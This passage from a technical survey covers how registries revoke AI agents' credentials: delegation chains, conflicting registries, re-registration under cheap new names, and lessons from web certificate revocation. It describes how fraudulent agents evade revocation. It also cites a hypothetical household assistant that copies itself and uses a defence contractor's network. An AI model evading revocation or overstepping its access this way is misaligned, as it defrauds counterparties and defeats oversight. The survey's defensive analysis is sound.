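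A dishonest log operator could also show one customer a version of the log without the revocation. Proofs that the log has only grown can expose this only if someone compares the versions that different people received. Outside parties would make this comparison, but Hood leaves the rules for them to a later draft.

### Evidence that travels with a request

An agent can present evidence of its own status so that the consumer doesn't have to contact the registry. Longley and colleagues let the holder of a credential attach the signed status list, which is called stapling. The consumer checks the signature and date, and can still fetch a newer list. A revoked agent will attach the most recent list that still shows it as valid. Stapling therefore has the same delay as downloading lists, but it improves privacy and works when the registry is briefly down.

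News of a revocation can also travel as a signed statement that anyone can pass on. *Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts* (Schrock, 2026) describes a small document that names what the signer revoked, when and why. It covers receipts, commitments and grants of authority for particular actions. The recipient must already hold the signer's public key from a trustworthy source, or an attacker could make a new key and "revoke" a rival's order. The statement must also match a hash of the action, so that nobody can apply the revocation of one order to another.

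A revocation statement never goes out of date, so a consumer doesn't have to discard an old warning, as it must with AGTP trust scores. But a fraudulent agent won't present a statement of its own revocation. If the invoicing agent arrives without one, the company can't tell whether the agent has been revoked, and Schrock requires separate, fresh evidence before a consumer may conclude that no revocation exists. These statements are most useful between parties that want to warn each other. A customer that has received one can forward it to another customer, who can verify it even while the registry is offline.

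### Which of these documents are standards

The general methods are much further along than the proposals written for agents. In early December 2026 the documents stood as follows:

| Document | Source | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Bitstring Status List v1.0 | Longley and colleagues | W3C Recommendation since 15 May 2025 |
| Token Status List | Looker and colleagues | Working group document, in editing before publication as an IETF Proposed Standard |
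| Shared Signals Framework 1.0 and CAEP 1.0 | OpenID Foundation | Final since September 2025 |
| CAEP Interoperability Profile | OpenID Foundation | Sent back for revision in September 2026 |
| AIP | Singla | Individual draft, due to expire on 12 December 2026 |
| ANS | Courtney and colleagues | Individual draft, April version due to expire on 15 October 2026 |
| AGTP log | Hood | Individual draft, May version due to expire on 27 November 2026 |
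| Revocation statements | Schrock | Individual draft, due to expire on 28 January 2027 |

A registry built today could use a finished status list for its credentials and Shared Signals for its regular partners, but it would still have to write its own rules for telling strangers that an agent, rather than one of its credentials, is no longer acceptable.

### Why no method is both immediate and always available

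Networks sometimes split, so that two working computers can't reach each other. Suppose the company loses its connection to the registry at 10:59 but can still exchange messages with the invoicing agent, and an invoice arrives at 11:01. The registry may have revoked the agent at 11:00 without the news getting through, or nothing may have changed. The company has the same information in both cases, so its software must do the same thing in both. It therefore risks either paying a revoked agent or refusing to pay one that hasn't been revoked.

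Better technology can make network splits between the registry and its consumers rarer, but it can't remove the choice between acting on possibly outdated information and waiting. During a split, push notices don't arrive, live checks get no answer, and lists get older. The registry could wait for every consumer to confirm the news before treating the revocation as complete, but then a single disconnected consumer could delay it for everyone and would still not have received the news. This trade-off is part of the CAP theorem, which concerns what a distributed system can guarantee when the network fails.

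A freshness limit lets each consumer choose a point between the two extremes. In a two-hour split, a company that accepts status information up to 15 minutes old can trade for at most the first 15 minutes. With a 24-hour limit, it may be able to trade throughout, but in the worst case it deals with a revoked agent for the whole two hours.

A smaller version of the problem remains even when the network works perfectly. The purchasing agent checks the invoicing agent's status and gets "active", the registry revokes the invoicing agent a tenth of a second later, and the payment goes out a tenth of a second after that. For one type of transaction, Schrock closes this gap by requiring that the revocation check and the commitment to act happen as a single step in one database. The system refuses the action if the revocation came first; otherwise, the revocation applies only to future actions.

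When the two records are in separate databases with no shared procedure, Schrock forbids the system to infer their order from the databases' clocks. The system must refuse or report that the outcome is undetermined. A bank that controls both its payments and its own agents' permissions could meet this rule. A company that relies on an outside registry when paying a stranger's agent usually could not, unless the registry took part in every payment.

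## Delegated agents, several registries and return under a new name

The fraud may continue even if a registry revokes the right agent and notifies every consumer on time. The agent may have passed its authority to other agents, or it may have a second registration elsewhere that is still active. Its operator may also register again under a new name.

### Revoking the middle of a chain

Suppose the supplier authorises an office agent, the office agent authorises a billing agent, and the billing agent authorises the invoicing agent. These grants form a delegation chain. At 12:00:00 the supplier revokes the billing agent because somebody has stolen its key.

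In AIP, an agent's token contains its whole delegation chain, with one signed grant for each link. Singla requires consumers to check the status of every agent in the chain, not only the one making the request. A consumer that follows this rule refuses the invoicing agent's token because it includes the billing agent, but the office agent keeps working because the billing agent isn't in its token.

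The supplier can also ask the registry to revoke all the agents below the billing agent. This option, called propagation, is off by default. If the supplier turns it on, the registry must write a separate revocation for each descendant within 15 seconds. Copies of the registry have another 45 seconds to catch up, so the whole process must finish within 60 seconds. The table shows how long a consumer that makes live checks could keep accepting the invoicing agent.

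| What the consumer checks | Without propagation | With propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent in the chain, at the main registry | Refuses from 12:00:00 | Refuses from 12:00:00 |
| Every agent in the chain, at a copy | Until 12:00:45 | Until 12:00:45 |
| Only the invoicing agent, at the main registry | Until a grant expires | Until 12:00:15 |
| Only the invoicing agent, at a copy | Until a grant expires | Until 12:01:00 |

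A consumer that checks only the invoicing agent breaks AIP's rules, but the mistake is easy to make because the shortcut saves two lookups per request and gives the right answer until someone revokes an agent higher up. Propagation also helps a company that subscribed to push notices about the invoicing agent alone. For low-risk requests, where consumers use a downloaded list, the delays last minutes instead of seconds.

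Leaving propagation off preserves the invoicing agent's identifier and its record of past work, but this is useful only if another agent can give it a new grant. After a key theft, the supplier should turn propagation on. In AIP, a parent agent generates its child's key, hands it over and must not keep a copy, but neither the registry nor a consumer can tell whether it kept one. If the billing agent kept a copy of the invoicing agent's key, the thief may now have that key too.

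### Partial revocations and lower limits

The supplier might want to keep the billing agent working but cut off the agents below it. AIP has a revocation type for this, and consumers must enforce it for sensitive requests. The matching rule for low-risk requests covers only the other three types. A consumer that followed it literally would find the billing agent on the list and still accept the invoicing agent. Singla can't have intended this, because he defines the type as removing the child agents' authority. Until he corrects the rule, the supplier should revoke the invoicing agent as well.

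Reducing a parent's permissions can also stop its children without any revocation. No agent may have wider permissions than the agent above it, and consumers must check every link in the chain. Singla describes a chain of three agents with transaction limits of 250, 300 and 200. The chain is invalid because the second limit exceeds the first, even though the third is lower than both.

If the supplier cuts the billing agent's limit from $300 to $100 while the invoicing agent's limit stays at $200, consumers must refuse the invoicing agent even for a $20 transaction until somebody lowers its limit too. They return the error insufficient_scope, so the supplier's staff may look for a software fault when the cause is their own change.

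This can happen at more points in a longer chain. AIP allows four agents in a chain by default and eleven at most. A failed lookup for any one of them also blocks a sensitive request.

### When a principal withdraws its authority

Suppose the supplier's finance director personally authorised the office agent, then leaves the company and withdraws that authority. Under AIP's rules, the tokens of all three agents become invalid at once, with or without propagation. Propagation in this case only adds records for auditors and search indexes. A consumer can still keep accepting the tokens until it makes its next live check or, for low-risk requests, gets its next list.

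All of this assumes each agent has its own identifier and grant. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a case where neither is true. A household assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection, consults another company's analysis service, and sends out small agents that shut down afterwards. Months later, investigators find that the new configuration has been using a defence contractor's network, and nobody can say which agent was responsible.

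If the seventeen copies shared the assistant's key, a registry would treat them all as one agent, and revoking it would stop all eighteen, including any that did nothing wrong. The analysis service acted on its own authority, so it wouldn't appear in the assistant's chain, and revoking the assistant wouldn't affect it. Arbel and his co-authors discuss legal penalties, which can't deter an agent if they fall on a different one. Revoking the wrong agent also fails to deter the one at fault, and leaves it free to continue.

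### Two registries, two answers

Courtney and colleagues want many organisations to run ANS registries, each issuing certificates and recording events in its own log. They leave to future work the rules for how the registries would cooperate, including a standards body like the one that governs web certificates.

Suppose the supplier has registered version 1.0.0 of its invoicing agent with two registries, North and South, and North revokes it. South still lists the agent as active, and the draft doesn't require South to act on North's decision. Each registry is authoritative only for its own registration and the identity certificate that goes with it.

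The supplier has a lot of control over which answer its customers see, because it publishes the DNS records that point to each registry's log. When North revokes the agent, North tells the supplier to delete the record pointing to North's log. Once the supplier does so, only South's record remains. A customer that follows DNS then finds an active agent and no sign of the revocation, even though everyone has followed the rules.

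A change of owner can cause a similar conflict. ANS registries detect such changes partly by comparing provider numbers, but each registry assigns its own. If the supplier sells its domain and the buyer registers with South, North has no comparable number for the buyer. North may learn of the sale only from a monitor, or when it next checks who controls the domain, for a renewal or new version.

Conflicting answers don't always mean fraud. The supplier may have closed its registration with North because it was moving to South. A customer should therefore read the reason for the revocation. The customer can learn little about the agent from a routine closure, but a stolen key is a serious warning if the supplier used the same key with both registries.

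AIP avoids the conflict because each principal names a single registry. But a dishonest principal could switch to a registry that has no record of its past. A consumer can protect itself by recording which registry a supplier names and, if the supplier later names a different one, checking the earlier registry too.

### Old copies in OpenAgenet

OpenAgenet can give conflicting answers even with a single authority. A central Root platform verifies and publishes agents. Indexers turn governance events into a readable record, discovery nodes copy and index what the Root publishes, and nodes and callers keep their own caches. Xu separates the sources of facts from copies derived from them, so when they disagree, the Root's signed record should prevail over a node's cache.

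Publications have sequence numbers, and each node tracks how far it has synchronised. Suppose one node has reached publication 5,020 and lists the invoicing agent as suspended, while another has reached only 5,000 and lists it as active. A consumer that compares the two positions can see that the second node is behind, but one that asks only the second node has no other position to compare. Xu also discusses caches that show an old snapshot first and refresh it in the background. This is convenient for browsing, but relying on the old snapshot just before a payment could lose the consumer money.

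Sequence numbers from separate Roots would not be comparable in this way. Xu lists coordination between several Roots as an area that needs further work.

### ERC-8004

ERC-8004, the Ethereum proposal whose registry has no revoked state, provides each blockchain with one registry for identities, one for reviews and one for independent checks of agents' work. An agent's full identifier combines the chain, the registry's address and a serial number. An agent registered on two chains therefore has two identifiers and two sets of reviews.

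An agent's registration file lists its registrations, but the agent's owner writes that file and could leave out the chain with the bad reviews. The identity is also a transferable token, so an owner can sell a well-reviewed identity to a stranger. A consumer that looks only at the reviews would not notice the sale.

The contracts have been live on Ethereum's main network since January 2026, according to *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for limiting payments to untrusted agents. A later revision of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) counted 530,266 registrations from 321,100 addresses on 16 chains by 1 September 2026. BNB Chain had 61% of the registrations, and Ethereum's main network had less than 10%. The number of working agents may be much smaller, because anyone can register and some people appear to register in bulk to collect free tokens.

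The registry for independent checks could give consumers better evidence than reviews, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found no main-network deployment of that registry on the chains it covered.

### How a consumer could notice a conflict

A consumer has to check more than one registry to notice that they disagree about an agent. It can search each one for the agent's domain, web address, wallet or company identifier. Under the ANS plan, consumers' software would download the root certificates of all approved registries, and it could use this collection as a list of registries to search. Each registry requires a separate lookup, and even a thorough check misses private registries, whose logs outsiders can't read.

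If one registry reports misconduct and four list the agent as active, following the majority makes little sense, because the four may not have learned of the misconduct yet. A company about to pay $50,000 should hold the payment and contact the supplier. But if companies always did this, one careless or hostile registry could interrupt an honest agent's business everywhere, so for small orders, going ahead with a spending limit may be more sensible.

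### Why cheap names weaken revocation

Suppose every registry has revoked the invoicing agent for fraud. Its owner then buys a new domain for, say, $15 and registers a new agent. ANS's target for processing a typical activation is under two minutes. AIP bans carrying reputation over from a revoked agent, so the new agent starts with neither the good reviews nor the bad ones.

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, randomly paired players choose whether to cooperate, occasionally make mistakes, and can change their names for free. If everyone treated newcomers well, a player could cheat, change names and be welcome again. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players until they have earned a reputation. Honest newcomers are treated poorly too, which is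 the social cost in the title. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable convention in the model achieves significantly more cooperation.

Suppose an established agent earns its owner $2,000 a month, while a new one earns $500 a month for its first six months. Starting again under a new name costs the owner $9,000 in lost earnings, plus $15 for the domain. A fraud that brings in $5,000 wouldn't cover that, but one that brings in $50,000 would. To deter the larger fraud, customers would have to keep newcomers' earnings this low for nearly three years, and every honest newcomer would lose $50,000 as well.

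Even that would deter only an owner who wants a long-term business, because someone who just wants to steal loses nothing by starting again as a newcomer. Customers therefore also need to limit how much they pay a new agent before they receive the goods.

### Starting scores

An AGTP agent whose trust score has fallen to 0.20 would gain by returning under a new name, since new agents should start at 0.40 or above. If new agents started at 0.05, hardly any agent would gain by returning, but consumers couldn't tell an honest newcomer from an agent with a terrible record.

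It is better to publish the amount of evidence alongside the score. An AIP registry that offers reputation data must include the agent's registration date and number of tasks. A consumer can then treat a score based on 10,000 tasks differently from the same score based on none. A new agent still has to build a reputation, but consumers can tell it apart from a known fraudster.

### Domain names and company identifiers

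A scoring service that tracks an ANS agent's domain keeps its record across versions, but a new domain is cheap and a new subdomain is free. The owner of example.com could move the agent from billing.example.com to billing2.example.com and start with a new record. The service could group all subdomains together, but on a hosting platform this would penalise hundreds of unrelated customers for one customer's behaviour.

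A Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is an international code for an organisation, and it stays the same when the organisation changes domains. ANS registrations can include one, which would let scoring services combine the records of all a company's agents, even across registries. On a hosting platform, the LEI identifies the customer and the provider number identifies the platform, so a warning can stay attached to the right one.

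But the LEI is optional in ANS, and a fraudster will leave it out unless customers insist on it. Because LEIs are public, the registry must also verify that the applicant is entitled to use the one it submits. A fraudster could still set up another company, but this is slower and more expensive than buying a domain and usually leaves a person's name on record. For an honest sole trader, the paperwork may cost more than the agent earns. The identifier also lets competitors see all of a company's registered agents in one place.

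Arbel, Goldstein and Salib go further and propose a new kind of legal entity for agents, the "A-corp". Identifiable humans would own it, AI agents would run it, and it could hold property and be sued. Its actions would need a digital certificate that identifies it. An A-corp that abandoned its name after a fraud would also lose its assets, which should deter it from committing one. But its managers could empty the accounts before anyone discovers the fraud. The proposal also depends on legislation, since Arbel and his co-authors don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough.

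### Identities tied to hardware

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes tying identities to physical devices. At the two strongest levels, an agent uses evidence signed by the manufacturer to prove that it controls a particular security chip in a computer or a particular plug-in security token. The registry records a fingerprint of the device and never lets that device support another identity. Drake requires a single worldwide index because the same chip could otherwise obtain an identity from each of two independent registries. Companies can still compete to enrol agents, but they all check the same index.

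This makes it expensive to create identities in bulk. If a token costs $50, a thousand fake identities cost $50,000. But returning once under a new name costs only $50, which won't stop anyone who has just stolen $50,000. Someone can also enrol at the lowest level with an ordinary software key and no hardware, so consumers benefit only if they demand a stronger level for risky transactions.

Honest operators face difficulties too. A company that runs 200 agents on one server could use the server's chip for only one of them and would need 199 tokens for the rest. An operator whose only enrolled device breaks can't recover the identity by showing a receipt for the device. Someone who buys a used computer can't use its chip for a new identity if the previous owner enrolled it.

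The permanent record is also a privacy risk, because a breach could reveal which devices belong to which agents. Drake requires the registry to encrypt the fingerprints. He concedes that a dishonest enrolment company could invent fingerprints for devices that don't exist, and that the index alone couldn't detect this.

Drake deliberately gives nobody the power to revoke an identity. The registry records whether an operator has retired its agent, and consumers and reputation services decide which agents to refuse. His system could make warnings harder for an agent to escape, but it relies on others to issue them.

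### Deposits and limits on losses

A registry could require a deposit that the operator loses if the agent commits fraud. If the registry can prove fraud only half the time, the deposit has to be at least twice the expected gain to deter it. For one altered $50,000 invoice, that is $100,000. An operator who sends such invoices to ten customers on the same day could gain $500,000, so a $100,000 deposit would not be enough.

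A deposit protects privacy better than an LEI because the operator doesn't have to reveal its name. But borrowing a $100,000 deposit at 8% costs $8,000 a year, which may keep a new supplier with good software but little money out of the market. Friedman and Resnick make the same objection to entry fees, which let others trust newcomers but exclude those who would earn too little to justify paying. The registry also needs a fair way to decide when an operator forfeits its deposit, or false accusations become profitable. ERC-8004 mentions validators that put up a stake when they check an agent's work, but leaves the penalties to other protocols.

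*AgentValve* limits the possible loss instead of trying to identify every fake agent. It cites measurements showing that ERC-8004 reviews rarely include declared evidence of a transaction and that manipulating scores costs very little. Each honest agent decides how much trust to extend to others, and these amounts limit what a stranger can receive. Suppose three honest companies each extend $1,000 of trust to a fraudster's group of agents. The group can obtain at most $3,000, whether it contains one identity or 10,000, because praise from within the group doesn't raise the limit. An honest newcomer that nobody vouches for starts with a limit of zero.

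Friedman and Resnick also discuss free, irreplaceable pseudonyms. An issuer checks each person's identity and gives them one pseudonym for a particular market, using encryption so that even the issuer can't connect the pseudonym to the person. A supplier could then trade without revealing its name, but couldn't come back after a revocation. Newcomers would pay nothing, and customers would have less reason to distrust them. The issuer would have to be reliable, because giving out second pseudonyms would defeat the scheme. A wrongly revoked supplier would have no other name to use, so this remedy needs a working appeals process more than the others do.

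## What measurements of web certificate revocation found

Nobody yet knows how closely registries and consumers would keep to the time limits in the agent specifications, but the web's certificate system has a much longer record. A certificate authority vouches for a website to browsers, and when it revokes a certificate, the news has to reach people it has never dealt with. Agent registries borrow methods from this system, including revocation lists and live status checks, which the web does through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). Researchers have measured how website owners, authorities and browsers each handle revocation.

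### Heartbleed

On 7 April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, the software that many websites used to encrypt connections. An attacker could send a one-byte message labelled as a much longer one, and the server would reply with up to 64 KB of its memory, which could include the site's private key. OpenSSL kept no record of these messages, so site owners couldn't tell whether anyone had copied their key. The safe response was to install the corrected software, get a new certificate with a new key, and revoke the old certificate.

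Researchers can usually see when an owner revoked a certificate but not when the owner should have. With Heartbleed, they knew when owners should have acted. Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, used roughly weekly scans of the internet to collect 628,692 valid certificates for the million most popular domains. Of these, 107,712 had been used by a vulnerable server and had not expired by the end of April. The first figure below comes from a slightly larger group of certificates.

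| Step | Share completed after three weeks |
|---|---|
| Correcting the server software | about 90% |
| Replacing the certificate | 27% |
| Revoking the old certificate | 13% |

Even among owners who replaced a certificate because of Heartbleed, 60% didn't revoke the old one, so anyone who had stolen its key could still impersonate the site. About 4% of the replacements used the same key, so they gave no protection if that key had been stolen.

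Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve 0.830 + 0.179e^(−0.073*x*) to the share of certificates still unrevoked after *x* days. The second term halves about every nine and a half days. The first is constant, so if the curve held beyond the three weeks of data, owners would never revoke 83% of the certificates.

The authorities' lists were not the main obstacle, since 95% of the authorities had signed a fresh list within the 24 hours before the researchers downloaded them. Revocations dropped every weekend, which suggests that they were waiting for people to act, although the data can't distinguish slow website owners from slow staff at the authorities. Of the seven administrators who answered an informal survey, the few who had revoked their certificates did so within 48 hours. Others thought their servers held nothing sensitive, or that they had fixed the software quickly enough, even though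 the bug was two years old when it became public.

Some of these owners may have been right about the risk, since Zhang and colleagues cite a study of old network traffic that found no sign of attacks before the announcement. But no owner could verify that their key was safe, and revoking the certificate would have removed the doubt.

### Which browsers checked

Revoking a certificate protects users only if their browsers check whether it has been revoked. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) examined about five million valid certificates from 74 internet scans. Before the Heartbleed bug, certificate authorities had revoked just over 1% of the unexpired ones. By March 2015, they had revoked over 8%, mostly because of Heartbleed. Some websites were still using certificates that they had asked an authority to revoke.

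To test browsers, Liu and colleagues created their own certificate authority and set each browser to trust it. They then built 244 test sites, some with revoked certificates and some whose status servers didn't respond, and ran the tests on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. The table shows the results for an ordinary website's own certificate.

| Browser | Did it check? | If it got no answer |
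|---|---|---|
| Chrome 44 | Not with the authority | Accepted the certificate |
| Firefox 40 | By live check only | Accepted the certificate |
| Safari 6 to 8 | Yes | Usually accepted the certificate |
| Internet Explorer 11 | Yes | Refused the certificate |
| All mobile browsers tested | No | Accepted the certificate |

Chrome did ask the authority about extended validation certificates, for which authorities verify the owner's identity more thoroughly. The two Android browsers asked websites to attach proof of their certificates' status and then ignored it, even when it showed that the authority had revoked the certificate.

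For other certificates, Chrome relied mainly on CRLSet, a list of selected revocations that Google sends to its users. Google capped the list at 250 KB, and it contained only 0.35% of the 11.5 million revocations that Liu and colleagues found. It included 41 of the 392 revocations for the thousand most popular domains. The list's main weakness was coverage, since the revocations that Google did include usually appeared within two days.

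Checking every certificate for revocation would have been a burden on browsers and their users. To check a randomly chosen certificate, a browser would typically have to download a 51 KB revocation list, and the largest list was 76 MB. A live check used less than 1 KB but made the user wait. Liu and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which certificate owners see little point in requesting revocation because browsers won't check for it, and browser makers see little point in checking because owners rarely request it.

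### Why browsers fail open

Most of these browsers failed open. Their makers didn't want a fault at an authority to make a working website unreachable, because users would blame the browser. The makers also worried that if browsers failed closed, attackers could take down thousands of websites by attacking one status server.

But failing open makes the check useless against the attacker it is meant to stop. To impersonate a website with a stolen key, a thief has to get between the user and the real site, for example by controlling the wireless network in a café. From there, the thief can also block the browser's request to the authority, so the browser gets no answer and accepts the revoked certificate. The check still catches revoked certificates when nobody interferes with the connection.

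Liu and colleagues argue that browsers should refuse the certificate and let customers' complaints push authorities to run better servers. Whether users could have tolerated that depends on how often the servers failed. Chung, Lok and colleagues (2018), in *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?*, measured this by asking 536 status servers about 14,634 certificates every hour for over four months, from six locations around the world. Of these servers, 211 had at least one outage, which usually lasted a few hours. Average failure rates ranged from 2.2% of requests in Virginia to 5.7% in São Paulo. (The paper also gives an overall average of 1.7%, which can't be right if those figures are.)

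When servers run by the certificate authority Comodo had an outage in April 2018, clients in three of the six locations couldn't check the certificates of about 163,000 popular domains, roughly a quarter of those tested, for two hours. If every browser had failed closed and relied on fresh live checks, users there would have lost access to these sites. The browser makers' fear was therefore reasonable, at least for checks made at the moment of use.

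### Must-Staple

A website can staple a signed statement of its certificate's status to each connection, so that the browser doesn't have to ask the certificate authority. Stapling alone doesn't stop someone who has stolen the certificate's private key, because the thief can leave out the statement and block the browser's live check. Must-Staple prevents this with an instruction in the certificate for the browser to refuse any connection without a valid statement. The thief can't remove the instruction without invalidating the authority's signature.

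Stapling should also make short outages tolerable. If a statement lasts four days and the website fetches the next one a day early, the website will still have a valid statement during a two-hour outage at the authority. But Chung (2019), in a summary also called *Is the web ready for OCSP Must-Staple?*, reports that neither Apache nor Nginx, two popular web server programs, fetched statements in advance.

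Firefox was the only major browser that enforced the Must-Staple instruction, and its iPhone version didn't. In the mailing-list thread *Feature request*, a reply on behalf of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, rejected the idea of enforcing it because Chromium's user metrics showed that Must-Staple wasn't ready. Only 29,709 of the 112.8 million valid certificates that Chung and colleagues examined used it.

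The protection Must-Staple gives also depends on how long the statements stay valid. Eleven of the status servers issued statements valid for more than a month, and the longest was valid for 1,251 days. A thief who saved the 1,251-day statement just before the certificate was revoked could keep attaching it for more than three years.

### How CRLite compresses the list

The alternative is to send every browser all the revocations in advance, so that it doesn't need to make a query that someone with a stolen key could block. Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues (2017), in *CRLite*, found a way to make the revocation data small enough to send.

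Their method uses Bloom filters. A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add a certificate, software runs it through several hash functions, each of which picks a position in the row, and changes the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a certificate, the software runs it through the same hash functions and checks the bits at the resulting positions. If any bit is 0, the certificate is not in the filter. If all are 1, it probably is, although other certificates may have set those bits. A filter of revoked certificates therefore flags every revoked certificate, but it sometimes also flags one that has not been revoked.

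CRLite removes these false alarms by testing the filter in advance on every known certificate. It puts the good certificates that the first filter wrongly flags into a second filter. The second filter will wrongly match some revoked certificates, which go into a third, and so on until no errors remain. Suppose a registry used this method for a million agents, of which it had revoked 10,000. With the settings that Larisch and colleagues use as their example, the first four filters would on average look like this:

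| Filter | What it stores | What it wrongly matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 revoked agents | 7,071 of the 990,000 good agents |
| 2 | Those 7,071 good agents | 5,000 of the 10,000 revoked agents |
| 3 | Those 5,000 revoked agents | 3,536 of the 7,071 good agents |
| 4 | Those 3,536 good agents | 2,500 of the 5,000 revoked agents |

A consumer checks an agent against the filters in order until one doesn't match. An agent that doesn't match the first filter is good. One that matches the first but not the second is revoked, and one that matches the first two but not the third is good.

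CRLite's filters take up about 1.44*r* log₂(*n*/*r*) + 4.2*r* bits for *r* revoked certificates out of *n*, or about 17 KB for the registry in the table. The IETF's compact status list is smaller, at 13.7 KB, because each credential contains its own position in the list. A new registry that can put a position in every credential has little reason to use CRLite. The filters are more useful for credentials issued without positions, or for combining the revocations of many issuers in one download.

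In January 2017, CRLite's filters covered 12.7 million revoked web certificates. A browser would download 10 MB at first and then an average of 580 KB a day. It could then refuse a revoked certificate without contacting anyone. A thief who blocked the daily update would only leave the browser with older filters, though the browser would still need a limit on their age.

The method also requires a complete list of certificates, because the filters may wrongly flag an untested certificate as revoked. On the web, public transparency logs make a nearly complete list possible. ANS registries also keep public logs, but a private registry would have to disclose its agents to whoever builds the filters. Agents registered since the last filter update would need a different check.

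### CRLite in Firefox and the end of OCSP

Mozilla took more than five years to make CRLite a standard feature of Firefox. Mozilla's *Introducing CRLite* (2020) describes trials that began in December 2019 in a test version of the browser. The early design used too much bandwidth, so Mozilla replaced the Bloom filters with a more compact structure. It turned CRLite on for all desktop users in 2025, starting with Firefox 137.

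*CRLite*, Mozilla's later account of the release, reports that users download an average of 300 KB a day and get updates every 12 hours. The data covers all four million revoked certificates in the public logs, while Chrome's CRLSet is twice that size and covers about 1% of them. As the share of Firefox's checks that used CRLite rose from zero to 80%, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds. These are Mozilla's figures for its own product, and they show that a browser can check every revocation without slowing down its users. They don't measure how many attacks CRLite has stopped.

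Authorities were giving up live checks at the same time. Let's Encrypt, which Chung and colleagues describe as the most popular authority, turned off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025 and now publishes only revocation lists. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, because each live check told the authority which website someone was visiting. Let's Encrypt had also said in 2024 that the service took considerable resources.

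The shutdown also ended Must-Staple at Let's Encrypt, which had issued 97% of the Must-Staple certificates in the 2018 sample. Under Let's Encrypt's timetable, all requests for such certificates would fail from 7 May 2025. Google's certificate authority, Google Trust Services, postponed its own withdrawal of OCSP to 1 May 2026 because some customers needed more time to stop depending on it (*OCSP Support Update*, 2025). Mozilla announced that Firefox 142 would stop making live checks for ordinary certificates.

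### Shorter certificate lifetimes

Authorities are also making certificates expire sooner, which limits the damage when revocation fails. After Heartbleed, a fifth of the certificates that owners had replaced but not revoked still had at least two years to run. When Mozilla described the Firefox release, the maximum lifetime was 398 days. Helme (2026), a security writer, says it is due to fall to 47 days by 2029. De Wet reported in *45-day certificates from May, says Let's Encrypt after dismantling OCSP* that Let's Encrypt planned to start issuing 45-day certificates in May 2026.

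Website owners can already choose much shorter certificate lifetimes. Let's Encrypt offers certificates that last 160 hours, partly because it considers revocation unreliable (*6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). The table below shows how long a thief could use a stolen key if the theft happened at a random point in the certificate's life and no browser learned of the revocation.

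| Certificate lifetime | Average time left for the thief | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| 398 days | 199 days | 398 days |
| 47 days | 23.5 days | 47 days |
| 160 hours | 80 hours | 160 hours |

In 2017, Larisch and colleagues found that browsers could typically keep a revocation list for seven days, which is eight hours longer than the 160-hour lifetime of a "six-day" certificate. If a browser's list were that old, expiry would stop someone who had stolen the certificate's private key at least as reliably as revocation.

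Six days is still a long time for an agent. An invoicing agent that sends 100 altered invoices an hour would send 16,000 in 160 hours, and up to 1,200 between Firefox's 12-hour updates. A registry could use updates every 12 hours for low-risk requests, but payments need fresher information.

### How far the comparison holds for agents

Agents can check a status automatically before every payment, but this alone doesn't make them safer than browsers, whose makers could also have automated checks and often chose not to. When a browser accepts a revoked certificate, the user may lose money but the browser maker doesn't. A company whose purchasing agent pays a revoked agent loses its own $50,000, so it has a stronger reason to accept the delay of a check. Delay is also less of a problem for a purchasing agent, because software can hold a payment for two hours, while a person will close a page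 that doesn't load.

Agent consumers will probably be harder to coordinate than browsers. Mozilla could turn on CRLite for all its desktop users with a software update. If thousands of companies write or configure their own purchasing agents, no single organisation can turn on status checks for all of them. Coordination could be more like the web's if the developers of a few widely used software libraries made the checks the default.

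After Heartbleed, owners often replaced a certificate but left the old one valid, even though its key might have been stolen. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend tools that replace and revoke certificates together. This is the Heartbleed lesson that applies best to agents. When an operator replaces an agent's key, a registry could ask whether the old one was stolen and, if so, revoke the old credential in the same request, so the operator doesn't have to remember to do it separately.

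Revocation for misconduct is much harder to automate than revocation for a stolen key. When a key has been stolen, the owner and its customers both want the credential to stop working, and someone who finds a copy of the key can prove they have it by signing a message. No similar test can show whether a supplier altered its bank details deliberately, and the supplier has a strong incentive to deny it. The web studies measured how owners responded to a known technical fault, so they contain little evidence about how long a dispute over misconduct would take.

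For the same reason, the 13% revocation rate is a poor predictor of the rate for agents. Customers who have lost money may push harder for revocation than administrators who only suspected that someone had copied a key. But these customers will often need either the cooperation of the operator they are accusing or a registry willing to overrule the operator.

A mistaken revocation also does more harm when the accusation is misconduct. A supplier whose agent is wrongly revoked for fraud may lose its customers, while a website whose certificate is wrongly revoked can get a new one and keep its domain name and customers. A registry therefore needs stronger evidence than a certificate authority does.

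Short lifetimes have a similar limitation. A web certificate authority will renew an ordinary certificate for anyone who still controls the domain, so a fraudulent supplier with its own domain could keep renewing its agent's six-day certificate for years. Expiry stops the agent only if someone decides that it has misbehaved and the issuer then refuses to renew.

Web certificate revocations also often lack a useful reason. Only about 1% of the revocations that Zhang and colleagues attributed to Heartbleed gave a compromised key as the reason. Mozilla reports that roughly half of all revocations still have no specified reason, and that the reasons given are often ambiguous. Browsers can work without a reason because they can refuse every revoked certificate, but a company deciding whether to trust an agent's earlier invoices needs to know whether the agent was retired or committed fraud. A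 fraudulent operator who can choose the reason will choose retirement, so the registry should record who supplied the reason and let investigators correct it later.

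## What tests, surveys and incidents show about cutting off AI agents

There is much less evidence on revoking AI agents than on revoking web certificates. Researchers have timed revocations in small prototypes, but these exact times apply only to the systems tested. Survey firms have asked managers whether they could stop an agent, and the answers show what managers believe they could do. Companies have also described incidents, though each report covers a single event.

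### How fast small prototypes cut off an agent

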